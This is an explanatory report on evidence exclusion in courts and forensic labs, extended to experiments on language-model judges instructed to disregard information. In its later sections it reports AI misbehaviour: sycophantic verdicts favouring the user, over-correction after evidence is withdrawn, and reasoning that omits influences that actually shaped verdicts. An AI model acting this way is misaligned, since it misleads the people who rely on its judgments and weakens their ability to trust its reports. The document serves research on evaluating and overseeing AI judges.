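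In *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law* (2006), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer also attacked the link between exclusion and juries. He argued that judges may share many of jurors' cognitive failings and that professionals tend to overestimate their own abilities, so many reasons for restricting what jurors hear would apply to judges too. *Is evidence law just for juries* (2007), a blog post on the article, adds that exclusion can push parties to find better evidence, as Nance also argued, whether a judge or a jury decides the case. In her reply, *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, Barbara Spellman welcomed Schauer's call for more data, since very few studies compare judges with jurors.

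Schauer argues that professional fact-finders need protection from some evidence, and Damaška argues that a court can't easily provide that protection unless someone other than the fact-finder does the screening. Both can be right, and if they are, a judge who sits alone needs rules that the judge can't fully enforce.

*Binding Hercules* describes two replies to Schauer that address this difficulty. Jennifer Mnookin suggested that judges relax the rules in bench trials because they realise they can't "unring the bell" after hearing the evidence. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thought that bringing in a second judge would be too cumbersome for overburdened courts.

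Maggie Wittlin's *Binding Hercules* proposes a division that takes fewer resources. Magistrate judges, who already handle many preliminary matters in US federal courts, would rule on evidence of privileged conversations, settlement talks and character. The trial judge would still rule on hearsay and expert testimony. Wittlin reasons that a judge who has just found an expert unreliable will probably discount the testimony, which may be enough, as Sklansky says of jurors. The extra work would be small, because a federal district judge conducts only about one full bench trial a year. The main difficulty is that if a party objects to a magistrate judge's ruling, the law requires a district judge to review it. If the trial judge conducts that review, they will see the evidence the magistrate judge was meant to screen out.

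### Italy's two case files

Under Italy's 1930 code of criminal procedure, an investigating judge compiled a dossier of evidence, and the trial court based its decision on that dossier. The replacement code of 1989 was meant to make the court rely on live testimony instead.

The prosecutor now gathers evidence in an investigation file. At a preliminary hearing, a judge who won't conduct the trial decides whether the case should go ahead. If it does, the court officials and parties assemble a separate file for the trial court. This file contains the defendant's criminal record, testimony that a judge took early because the witness might become unavailable, and records of things that can't be repeated in court, such as a search. Most witness statements to the police or the prosecutor stay in the prosecutor's file, which the defence can read but the trial judges can't. The two sides can agree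 to move documents into the trial file.

Much of this sorting depends on the type of document, so nobody has to estimate how much each item would prejudice the court. It takes less work and is more predictable than ruling on items one at a time, but it is also cruder. It keeps out reliable statements along with unreliable ones, and it lets the trial judges see the defendant's criminal record, which an American court would often keep from a jury.

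The trial itself is the larger expense, because witnesses have to repeat in court what they have already told investigators. Italy therefore offers several shortcuts, listed in Antigone's *Trial Waiver Systems in Europe*. In one, the abbreviated trial, a defendant accepts judgment based largely on the investigation file in return for a lighter sentence if convicted. The judge then reads the material that the double file would have withheld.

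Withheld statements can also get into a full trial. If a witness contradicts an earlier statement, a party may read that statement aloud to challenge the testimony. Under the original code, the judges could use the statement to decide whether to believe the witness, but generally not as proof of what it described. This is a limiting instruction for professional judges, who must make the same distinction that jurors find difficult.

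In 1992, amid a campaign of Mafia violence, Italy's Constitutional Court and then the legislature loosened the restriction by allowing courts to use many earlier statements as proof. Canestrini Lex, an Italian law firm, says that the strict separation between investigation and trial did not survive the first years after the reform. A constitutional amendment in 1999 and a law in 2001 restored much of the original restriction.

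Comparing verdicts before and after each change would reveal little about the double file, because Italy was also changing much else about its trials and fighting organised crime. Pressure on the separation was greatest when witnesses were afraid to repeat their accusations in court. Their earlier statements could then be the best evidence of very serious crimes, which made a strong case for letting judges read them.

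### Chile's preparatory hearing

Until 2000, a single judge in Chile investigated a crime, made the accusation and decided the case. The code that replaced this system gave investigation and accusation to prosecutors and divided the judicial work between two courts. *La prueba ilícita ante la bifurcación del tribunal penal* (Aristegui Spikin, 2020) treats this division as a test of Damaška's argument in a system without a jury, because professional judges sit in both courts.

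The first judge, called the *juez de garantía*, supervises the legality of the investigation. Before trial, the two sides bring their lists of proposed evidence to a preparatory hearing before this judge. The judge can exclude evidence that is clearly irrelevant, repetitive, about facts that everyone knows, or obtained in violation of fundamental rights, and then issues an order listing the admitted evidence. A separate panel of judges tries the case and should never encounter the excluded items.

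In practice, the gatekeeper excludes little. Duce (2020), in *La etapa de preparación del juicio oral*, reports that the average preparatory hearing shrank from 37.4 minutes in 2006 to 16.4 minutes in 2014. In a sample of 104 hearings in Santiago in 2019, the average was under 14 minutes, and the hearings had to cover several matters besides evidence. When defence lawyers argued for excluding something, they spent an average of 2 minutes and 22 seconds on it. In 66% of the hearings, the judge neither asked for information nor had any exchange with the lawyers. Duce calls the hearing a passageway through which almost everything enters, including expert reports and eyewitness identifications of doubtful quality.

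Duce offers several explanations. The lawyers say they have too many cases to prepare properly. They also divide their work by courtroom rather than by case, so whoever is on duty argues from a short note. In the Santiago sample, the public defender responsible for the case appeared in only 10% of the hearings that public defenders handled, and the responsible prosecutor in 3%. Many lawyers and judges also think the professional judges at trial can decide how much weight to give unreliable evidence. This fits Park's prediction that a gatekeeper screening evidence for a fellow judge would be much less likely to exclude it.

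The rules on appeal may add to the problem. In a recent case, Chile's constitutional court, the Tribunal Constitucional, quotes an article of the code that lets only the prosecution appeal against the order that follows the hearing, and only over certain exclusions. A judge therefore risks an immediate appeal by excluding illegal evidence but not by admitting it. But Leiva López (2021) worries in *Limitaciones a la facultad de exclusión de prueba del juez de garantía* that judges have too much power to exclude evidence and could use it arbitrarily. Both complaints could be justified, because a judge who seldom excludes evidence may still do so arbitrarily.

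The hearing takes little time, but poor screening may cause delays later. Between 2006 and 2015, the average wait for a trial date rose from 32 to 48.2 days. Duce suspects that courts were reserving more time because they had more evidence to hear, although the trials themselves became slightly shorter, from 5.1 to 4.7 days.

Aristegui Spikin describes two ways in which illegal evidence can still contribute to a conviction. First, the judge at the preparatory hearing may admit it under exceptions to the exclusionary rule that Chile's Supreme Court has adopted from American law, such as one for police who acted in good faith. Second, that judge may admit an item wrongly. The Supreme Court then expects the trial judges to give it "negative weight", which means leaving it out of their reasoning and explaining why, in effect instructing themselves to disregard it.

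Following this instruction can leave the defendant worse off. The illegal item may remove the trial judges' reasonable doubt without their realizing it, but their written reasons will mention only the lawful evidence. If the defendant seeks to annul the verdict, the Supreme Court can answer that the violation made no difference because the judges didn't rely on the item. According to Aristegui Spikin, the court can't review whether the remaining evidence was strong enough, because that question is outside the scope of the appeal.

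Writing out their reasons before deciding may still help judges. *Binding Hercules* describes an experiment by Zhuang Liu in which Chinese judges decided whether a woman had used excessive force in self-defence. Some learned that she was a corrupt official. This made judges who decided immediately significantly harsher, but it had no significant effect on those who wrote their reasons first. The result is encouraging for cases where prejudicial information has little bearing on the charge, but it is less relevant to convincing evidence that is illegal.

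Chile also illustrates why excluding evidence may not change how people gather it. Aristegui Spikin asked the national police how many of their 2017 arrests the courts had later declared illegal, and the police replied that they didn't record this. People can't learn from a ruling they never hear about. Similarly, developers who hope AI debaters will learn from a gatekeeper to avoid forbidden arguments would have to feed its rulings back into training.

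Chile introduced the new code region by region between 2000 and 2005. Each region received public trials, new prosecutors and the two-court system together, so even a careful comparison between regions couldn't isolate the effect of the separate gatekeeper. The later figures are more useful as a warning that a gatekeeper can formally exist but do very little.

### Diplock trials in Northern Ireland

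In 1973, the British government removed juries from trials for terrorist offences in Northern Ireland. Lord Diplock, a senior judge, had advised this because he feared that paramilitary groups would intimidate jurors. A single judge decided each case instead. Many prosecutions depended on a confession that the accused had made during police questioning and later disputed.

When the defence challenged a confession, the judge held a separate hearing on how the police had obtained it. In an ordinary trial the jury would have left the room, but here the same judge could go on to decide guilt. Judges who excluded a confession still knew its contents, and those who admitted it had often already decided to believe the police over the accused about the interrogation before hearing the rest of the defence case. Legislation allowed a judge who excluded a confession to send the case to a different court,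 but the trial then had to start again.

In *Judge Without Jury* (1995), John Jackson and Sean Doran found that trials without a jury kept their adversarial form, with each side calling and questioning witnesses, but that the accused lost some of the protection that a contest before a jury provides. They called this loss an adversarial deficit, and returned to it in *Addressing the Adversarial Deficit in Non-Jury Criminal Trials* (1997). They were concerned not only about confessions but also that a professional judge hears similar accusations and defences year after year, whereas jurors come to a case fresh.

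Diplock judges had to explain their convictions in writing, and a convicted defendant could appeal without permission. These safeguards let an appeal court check whether the stated reasons supported the verdict. But, as in Chile, they couldn't reveal an influence that the judge hadn't noticed or mentioned.

Conviction rates can't show how much harm came from having the same judge rule on evidence and decide guilt in Diplock cases. These cases involved different crimes and police methods from ordinary jury trials, and the rules on confessions were looser. A fairer test would have been to take cases in which a judge had excluded a confession, randomly assign half of them to a new judge, and compare the verdicts.

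According to a review by Kilcommins, Jackson and Doran thought that copying jury-trial procedures into judge-only trials was not necessarily the best way to protect the accused. Similarly, besides adding a gatekeeper, a developer could protect a debate judge by limiting what the judge decides or requiring it to give reasons, though neither of these two measures removes information the judge already has.

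### Case managers in forensic laboratories

A fingerprint examiner comparing a crime-scene print with a suspect's may also learn that the suspect has confessed. The confession is good evidence of guilt, but it doesn't show whether the ridges on the two prints match. If it influences the examiner, the jury may count it twice, once as a confession and again as part of the fingerprint evidence.

The suspect's own print can also bias the examination. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a print connected with the Madrid train bombings. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, using Mayfield's clear prints to decide which features they could see in the blurred one.

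Some laboratories address both problems by giving the police file to a case manager, who decides what the examiner needs to know. Under a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, the examiner first receives only the print from the scene and records its features. The case manager then releases the suspect's print for comparison. The examiner may revise the original record but must document the change. The case manager releases other relevant information only when the examiner needs it. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) suggests ordering information by how relevant and objective it is and how strongly it might bias the examiner.

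Sequential unmasking avoids much of the harm of excluding evidence at trial because it withholds information only from someone who doesn't need it. The examiner can compare two prints without knowing about a confession, and the court can still consider the confession when it decides who committed the crime.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) gives evidence from a small experiment that context can change a fingerprint examiner's conclusion. Five experienced examiners each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match several years earlier, but were led to believe that it was the pair mistakenly matched in the Mayfield case. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one repeated the original conclusion.

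Examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without new context. In a larger study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Print Examiners* (Ulery et al., 2012), examiners repeated about 89% of their identifications when they saw the same prints again months later. Four changes out of five is far more than that rate implies. But the Mayfield story was an unusually strong suggestion, and everyday case information probably has a smaller effect.

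DNA analysis can involve judgement too, especially when a sample contains material from several people. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used DNA data from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that another man had implicated the suspect, and concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other analysts without that information. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the data inconclusive. This suggests that knowing about the accusation influenced the original analysts, but the two groups also came from different laboratories, which may have had different standards.

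Examiners object that they sometimes need context. A fingerprint examiner may need to know that a print came from a curved bottle, because the surface can distort it. The objection is strongest in forensic pathology, where the circumstances of a death can help distinguish an accident from a homicide. In *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror and colleagues (2021) gave 133 pathologists the same medical findings about a dead child. Those told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend were more likely to call the death a homicide than those told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Critics replied that the caretaker's relationship to the child is relevant to deciding how the child died. Because the experiment changed race and caretaker together, it can't show how much of the difference came from each.

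The case manager therefore needs to know the examiner's exact question. If the pathologist's task is only to describe the injuries, the caretaker's identity is irrelevant. If the task is to say how the child died, it may be relevant, but the court must then avoid counting it again when considering the caretaker's guilt. Sequential unmasking is a compromise in which the pathologist records the medical findings first, then documents how the circumstances changed the conclusion.

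The arrangement takes staff time, because the case manager must understand both the investigation and the science. In a small laboratory with at least two examiners, they can manage each other's cases. Information also leaks through the evidence itself, since a handwriting examiner who has to study a threatening letter will usually read the threat. A colleague who checks a comparison may also already know the first examiner's answer.

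The experimental evidence that context can bias examiners is stronger than the evidence that case managers make real casework more accurate, because laboratories seldom learn the true answer in a real case. Laboratories can measure accuracy by slipping test cases with known answers into the ordinary workload, as the Houston Forensic Science Center does. A laboratory could then randomly vary how much context accompanies each test case and count the errors, including any that examiners make because they were told too little.

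## Experiments with language models told to disregard information

The results for jurors and professional judges may not apply to a model judge, which has no authority to defend and faces no appeal court. Researchers have tested how well language models disregard information in tasks such as grading texts, deciding on loans and checking citations. The results vary widely between models and tasks. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and none was among the strongest available in December 2026.

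### Why the excluded text stays available

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most current models are decoder-only transformers. In every layer, they compute two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, a step called attention uses the keys to set how much to draw on each earlier token, then combines the values in those proportions. The model stores the keys and values and reuses them for every token that follows.

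An instruction to disregard an item adds tokens but doesn't remove the item's keys and values, so the model has to give them little weight. Because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, an instruction placed after the item can't change anything the model has already computed. Suppose a model judge reads a forbidden claim and a rebuttal, then writes a provisional score before a ruling excludes the claim. The stored values for the rebuttal and the score may contain information from the claim, so the claim could affect the verdict even if the model then gave no weight to the claim's own tokens.

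In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) examined which parts of a conversation a model's answer depends on. In one task, the model first chose a candidate who had priority. The researchers then withdrew the priority, so the model had to choose the candidate with the highest score. When they blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the original evidence, which included the scores, and to the model's earlier answer, average accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 90.7%. The scores evidently reached the answer by another route, since the other tokens in the prompt and the tokens the model generated could still attend to them.

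In a fresh context, the excluded tokens never enter the computation, so later tokens have nothing to carry forward.

### Model judges shown an earlier score

When an AI system revises a text that scored badly, the old score may still be in the prompt when a model judges the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the old score affects the new one. Eight models graded 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In one condition, the prompt also included a note describing the text as a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose that score at random from below the passing mark and never changed the text, so the score carried no information about quality.

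Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. It fell by about a quarter of a point for three other models and by less than a tenth for two. Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable change. The share of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Claude was the newest model in the group, released in September 2025, so the problem isn't confined to older or smaller models.

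These shifts resemble the professional judges' response to settlement demands. But nobody had told the models to ignore the earlier score, and a genuine earlier score would usually be worth considering. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 and a single summary, the researchers warned the model judge to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They also tried asking the model judge to analyse the text step by step before scoring.

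| Prompt | Average score without the note | Average score with the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Warning to disregard the note | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning raised GPT-4.1's scores but did not make it better at ignoring the note. A judge that saw neither the note nor the warning gave 4.25, and a judge that saw both gave 4.04, so the residual influence is 0.21 points, about half of the original effect. But the warning also raised the score by 0.25 when there was no note. Between two judges that both received the warning, the note lowered the score by as much as it did without the warning.

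This exposes a weakness in the three-group design from the start of the report. If an instruction changes verdicts by itself, comparing instructed judges with judges who received neither the item nor the instruction can make the instruction seem more or less effective than it is. An experiment with language models can fix this by adding a fourth group that gets the instruction but not the item.

The warning did stop the size of the earlier score from affecting the new one. Without it, a higher earlier score led to a higher new score. The shift that remained with the warning came from the presence of the note as a whole. In a separate test on a piece of creative writing, describing the text as a revision lowered GPT-4.1's average score from 5.00 to 4.80 even with no earlier score in the prompt, and the full note lowered it to 4.36. A gatekeeper who deleted only the number might therefore leave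 some of the note's effect in place.

Kapetanovic and colleagues got a better result from the same warning on real data from a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. GPT-4.1 sorted messages into three categories, and the researchers compared its choices with human labels. They tested 219 of the messages with and without a wrong category in the prompt, presented as the earlier verdict. The wrong category lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% in both cases.

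Some influence remained despite the warning, although the average doesn't show it. GPT-4.1 switched 7 of the 163 messages it had classified correctly to the wrong category it had seen, but changes in the other direction cancelled these out. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. The warning also helped less with another 222 messages, which an older classifier had got wrong. After the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of these mistakes when it saw the old verdict, compared with 29.7% when it didn't.

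The warning may have worked better here because choosing among three defined categories is a narrower task than choosing a number. Professional judges also did better when they could answer a narrow question from the admitted evidence than when they had to set damages for a lost arm. But the rest of the study gives this idea little support, because without a warning, scores for factual answers, which have clearer standards, shifted at least as much as scores for creative writing. The difference could have many causes, since there was only one summary and one set of messages, both from GPT-4.1.

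### Instructions compared with a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested several ways of asking a model to ignore a person's race and gender. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither race nor gender.

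The models were GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024. The researchers measured each answer in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A rise from a 50% to a 98% chance of "yes" is about 3.9 logits. The table gives the average distance between each model's answer and its blinded answer.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
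|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Question about what it would decide if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Redacted version added to the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every intervention moved both models further from the answers they gave when blinded. For the last row, the researchers gave the model the full description, then a redacted one, and asked it to imagine that it had never seen the first. This is close to striking an argument from a debate transcript while leaving the original above it, and it moved both models further from their blinded answers than a plain instruction to ignore the information did.

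The same interventions mostly reduced the differences between racial and gender groups, and no significant differences remained after in-context redaction. A model can therefore treat groups more equally and still not make the decisions it would have made without seeing race or gender. One reason is that the instruction to ignore race and gender made both models more likely to say "yes" in general, much as the warning in the grading experiment made GPT-4.1 more generous.

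The developer's reason for excluding the information determines which of the two measures matters. Smaller group differences are an improvement if the aim is equal treatment, but an instruction that moves all the answers in one direction may do harm if the aim is an accurate decision on the remaining facts.

The distances in logits can also exaggerate the practical effect. A change from a 99.9% to a 99.999% chance of "yes" is 4.6 logits, but the answer is "yes" almost every time in both cases. Readers therefore can't tell from the averages how many decisions the instructions reversed.

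Christian and Mazor's second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, including one between roommates about when to wash the dishes, and gave the models both sides' accounts. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.34 logits. Asking it to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine not knowing, reduced the bias, but a bias of at least 2.5 logits remained. Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 logits against the user.

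The researchers then gave each model an answer from a copy of itself that had seen only a redacted prompt. This worked better than any of the instructions. In the decisions about loans and promotions, both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and no significant group differences remained. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user, but 76% when it didn't.

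The authors infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the user's identity still influenced the answer and the copy's opinion didn't always outweigh it. Either way, a judge who can see both the excluded information and the blinded copy's verdict can still override that verdict. Using the copy's verdict directly prevents this.

### Over-correction after evidence is withdrawn

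A judge can also fail by giving up a conclusion that the remaining evidence still supports. If a court strikes a confession but fingerprints and a video still prove the defendant's guilt, a fact-finder who acquits because the confession is gone has over-corrected.

Park and colleagues tested for this error in ten open-weight models, all released in 2024 or later and with at most 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score.

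Before the withdrawal, all ten models answered every question correctly. Afterwards, their average accuracy was 46.7%. When someone other than B had the highest score, and the answer should therefore have changed, average accuracy was 93.1%. Many of the models seem to have treated the withdrawal as a sign that their answer was wrong. Some of their explanations fit this, because they ignored the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two.

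The researchers found the same problem in three harder tasks. The table covers only cases in which the original answer remained correct.

| Task | Accuracy before withdrawal | Accuracy after withdrawal | After withdrawal, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% |
| Tracking events in a short story | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% |
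| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% |

Some of the fall in the logic problems may occur because the remaining evidence is harder to reason from. A fairer comparison would give a fresh copy of the model only that evidence. Difficulty doesn't explain the result in the candidate task, because picking the highest of three numbers is easy.

The averages also hide large differences between models. In the candidate task, Llama-3.1-8B kept the correct answer 91% of the time, while Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer model, kept it only 17% of the time. A model's size and age therefore don't reliably predict how it will respond to a ruling.

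Better instructions helped only slightly. The researchers asked five of the models to review the remaining evidence, verify their earlier answer or judge afresh. Asking them to review the remaining evidence worked best, raising accuracy in these cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate. On one set of logic problems, all of these instructions slightly reduced accuracy.

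Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned the same five models separately on each task, using examples with correct answers. When the original answer remained correct, accuracy rose by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But little of this improvement carried over to new tasks. Models trained only on choosing candidates improved by 2 to 6 points on the other three. They may have learned a pattern specific to the task, not how to reassess evidence. A developer who trained a judge to handle rulings on one type of argument would have to test it again on every other type.

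If the judge in a debate sees an argument that is later struck out, over-correction might make a debater with three good arguments lose, because the judge treats the loss of one as a reason to reject the conclusion. An opponent who knew this could attack whichever argument was easiest to get struck out, even if it added nothing to the other two. Removing the argument before the judge reads the transcript avoids this.

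### Judges who set an unreliable record aside

The most encouraging results come from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), which tested more recent models. The judges had to check whether an answer cited a technical standard that was still in force. The prompt contained the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited document and a newer one, and a careful reader could often work out from these that the newer document had replaced the cited one.

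The researchers sometimes added a line from an official-looking record. They had deliberately deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it listed some replaced documents as still in force. In other conditions, they labelled the same line as an unverified note from an automated system or warned that the record was incomplete. The record wrongly listed 24 outdated citations as current, and the table shows how many of these each judge caught.

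| Judge | No record | Record, no caution | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The record made every judge much worse, but a brief warning reversed most or all of the decline for three of the four. The improvement is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. For Claude, which had lost only eight catches, it is just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.062).

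The cautions also brought back mistakes that the record had helped the judges avoid. Without the record, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With the record, which correctly listed these documents as current, it objected to none. After the two kinds of caution, it objected to 10 and 8. Shah and colleagues treat this as a drawback, because a better judge would have kept using the record where it was right. For someone who wants the judge to disregard the record completely, it is a sign of success, since the judge made about as many errors of each kind as one that had never seen the record.

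Several differences could explain why this caution worked when the warning in the grading experiment didn't. The judges were newer, and they could see other evidence that contradicted the record. The caution also gave them a reason to doubt the record, whereas the warning about earlier scores only told GPT-4.1 not to use them. Mock jurors likewise complied better when the judge called a recording unreliable than when the judge called it illegal. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the same judges and record, and replace the caution with a statement that the record is accurate but the rules forbid using it.

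If instructions to disregard information work by giving a reason to doubt it, they will work best for accuracy-based exclusion, because a developer can truthfully call a misleading item unreliable. The developer couldn't truthfully say this about an accurate item excluded on policy grounds.

### Knowledge that the model brings with it

Jurors are supposed to decide from the evidence, not from what they already know about the case. Similarly, a model asked to grade answers against a reference is supposed to rely on that reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 model judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge following the instructions should then accept an answer that matches the wrong reference and reject the correct answer.

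Shah and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that models don't always follow misleading information. It doesn't show that judges are good at ignoring information, because their task was to follow the reference answer and set aside their own knowledge, which many of them couldn't do. When the researchers replaced the reference answers to a set of science questions with random ones, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Accuracy barely fell when the substituted reference matched what the judge already believed, so the judges had understood the task.

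A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. But step-by-step reasoning helped when the wrong reference was plausible, so it seems to do the most harm when the reference obviously conflicts with the model's knowledge.

Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5, from August 2025, lost at most 2.8 points on any test. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while a version that reasons before answering lost 13.8. This is good evidence that some models can disregard their own knowledge when comparing two short answers, but weaker evidence that a judge can assess a long argument while ignoring one part of it.

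A gatekeeper can't remove knowledge that a model acquired in training. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test of two judges in which researchers removed the relevant evidence for 300 claims and left only material about other claims. The smaller judge still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference label. The larger judge reached a verdict on 21, and 17 matched. Some of the matches could be lucky guesses, but others may come from knowledge of the claims. Before assuming that a blinded judge doesn't know about an item, a developer should check whether the judge can answer the question with no evidence.

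### Sympathetic defendants and simulated jurors

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether a model would ignore legally irrelevant information by repeating an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided an appeal by a military officer convicted of helping others commit war crimes. In some versions the officer regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the court and showed no remorse. The legal question was the same in every version, but precedent favoured the prosecution in some and the defence in others.

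The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic officer's conviction than the sympathetic officer's. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, decided 100 versions of the appeal and was 6 points less likely to uphold the unsympathetic officer's conviction than the sympathetic officer's, but this difference was not significant. GPT-4o also followed precedent more closely than the judges did.

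This experiment doesn't test an instruction to disregard information, because the researchers never told GPT-4o to ignore sympathy. Such an instruction would also have had little to remove, since sympathy had little influence on GPT-4o, just as the old convictions failed to affect mock jurors.

The result also varied with the model. Posner and Saran later ran the experiment eight times on four models that could read the full case file. Sympathy had an effect in four of the runs, and in one of those it worked against the sympathetic officer. They suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it had read a summarised file. Differences between the models, or chance, are more likely explanations, because they had summarised only the precedent and the trial judgment. GPT-4o received the full statement of facts and lawyers' briefs, which contained the details about the officer's character.

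Instructions had unexpected effects here as well. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it still didn't, but it stopped following precedent to a measurable degree. Because an instruction about one factor can change how a model uses another, developers who tell an AI judge to disregard an item should check whether its use of the admitted evidence also changes.

*Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 acted as jurors in a sexual assault case from an earlier study of people. The researchers varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay before the report. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64% and people put it at 59%, but the models voted to convict in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people.

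In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases. Wu compared verdicts with and without an emotional statement by the defendant. For every model, at least two thirds of verdicts stayed the same. On average, the statement made verdicts harsher for 15 models and more lenient for the other five.

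Both simulations measure how admissible information affects a verdict, and neither tells the jurors to disregard anything.

A direct test could use the three-group design to give language models the case in which mock jurors heard an unauthorised recording of a confession. A fourth group would get a general instruction to disregard illegal recordings in a case that contained none. Researchers could tell some models that the recording was unreliable and others that it was accurate but illegal.

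Researchers would first have to adjust the case, because one that divides people evenly may not divide models evenly. If a model convicts only 21% of the time, evidence that favours the defence can't lower that rate by much. They should also write new facts, since a model may have read a published case and its results during training.

### Why written reasons can't prove that a judge ignored something

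If a developer asks a model judge to explain its verdict and the explanation doesn't mention the excluded item, the item may still have influenced the verdict. The model writes the explanation with the item still in its context, and the instruction to disregard the item also implies that a good explanation should leave it out.

Human judges' explanations also leave out influences on their decisions. In the war crimes experiment, the federal judges were harsher on the unsympathetic officer, but none of their written explanations mentioned sympathy. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, its verdicts now differed significantly between the two officers, but its reasons still didn't mention sympathy. According to the paper's description, GPT-4o was harsher on the sympathetic officer, the reverse of the human judges' bias.

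An explanation can also mention an item that had no detectable influence on the verdict. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to consider sympathy, it often described the officer's later work for reconciliation and then dismissed it, and sympathy had no measurable effect on its verdicts.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints in the prompt and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The reasoning is still worth reading, because a line such as "the earlier score was low, so I'll mark this down" reveals a real problem, but the absence of such a line is much less informative about whether the model disregarded the score.

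Newer models also leave things out. In the experiment on outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 23 of 24 faults when the record wrongly listed the documents as current, each time passing the answer without reporting any problem. It had caught almost all of the same faults when it had no record. Shah and colleagues then let the judges report that the record conflicted with the other evidence, and Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults. Some of its earlier failures to report a problem therefore happened because the form had no place to report a conflict. GPT-5.5 used the new option only twice and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, so a better form wouldn't solve the problem for every judge.

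Requiring a judge to give reasons before its verdict doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow from them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an experiment in which model judges first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then decided whether the evidence supported it, refuted it or conflicted. The judges sometimes chose one side when the correct answer was that the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence against its own verdict in 18 of 27 such cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. A judge can reasonably list an item and give it little weight, but these lists didn't reliably indicate how the judge would use the evidence.

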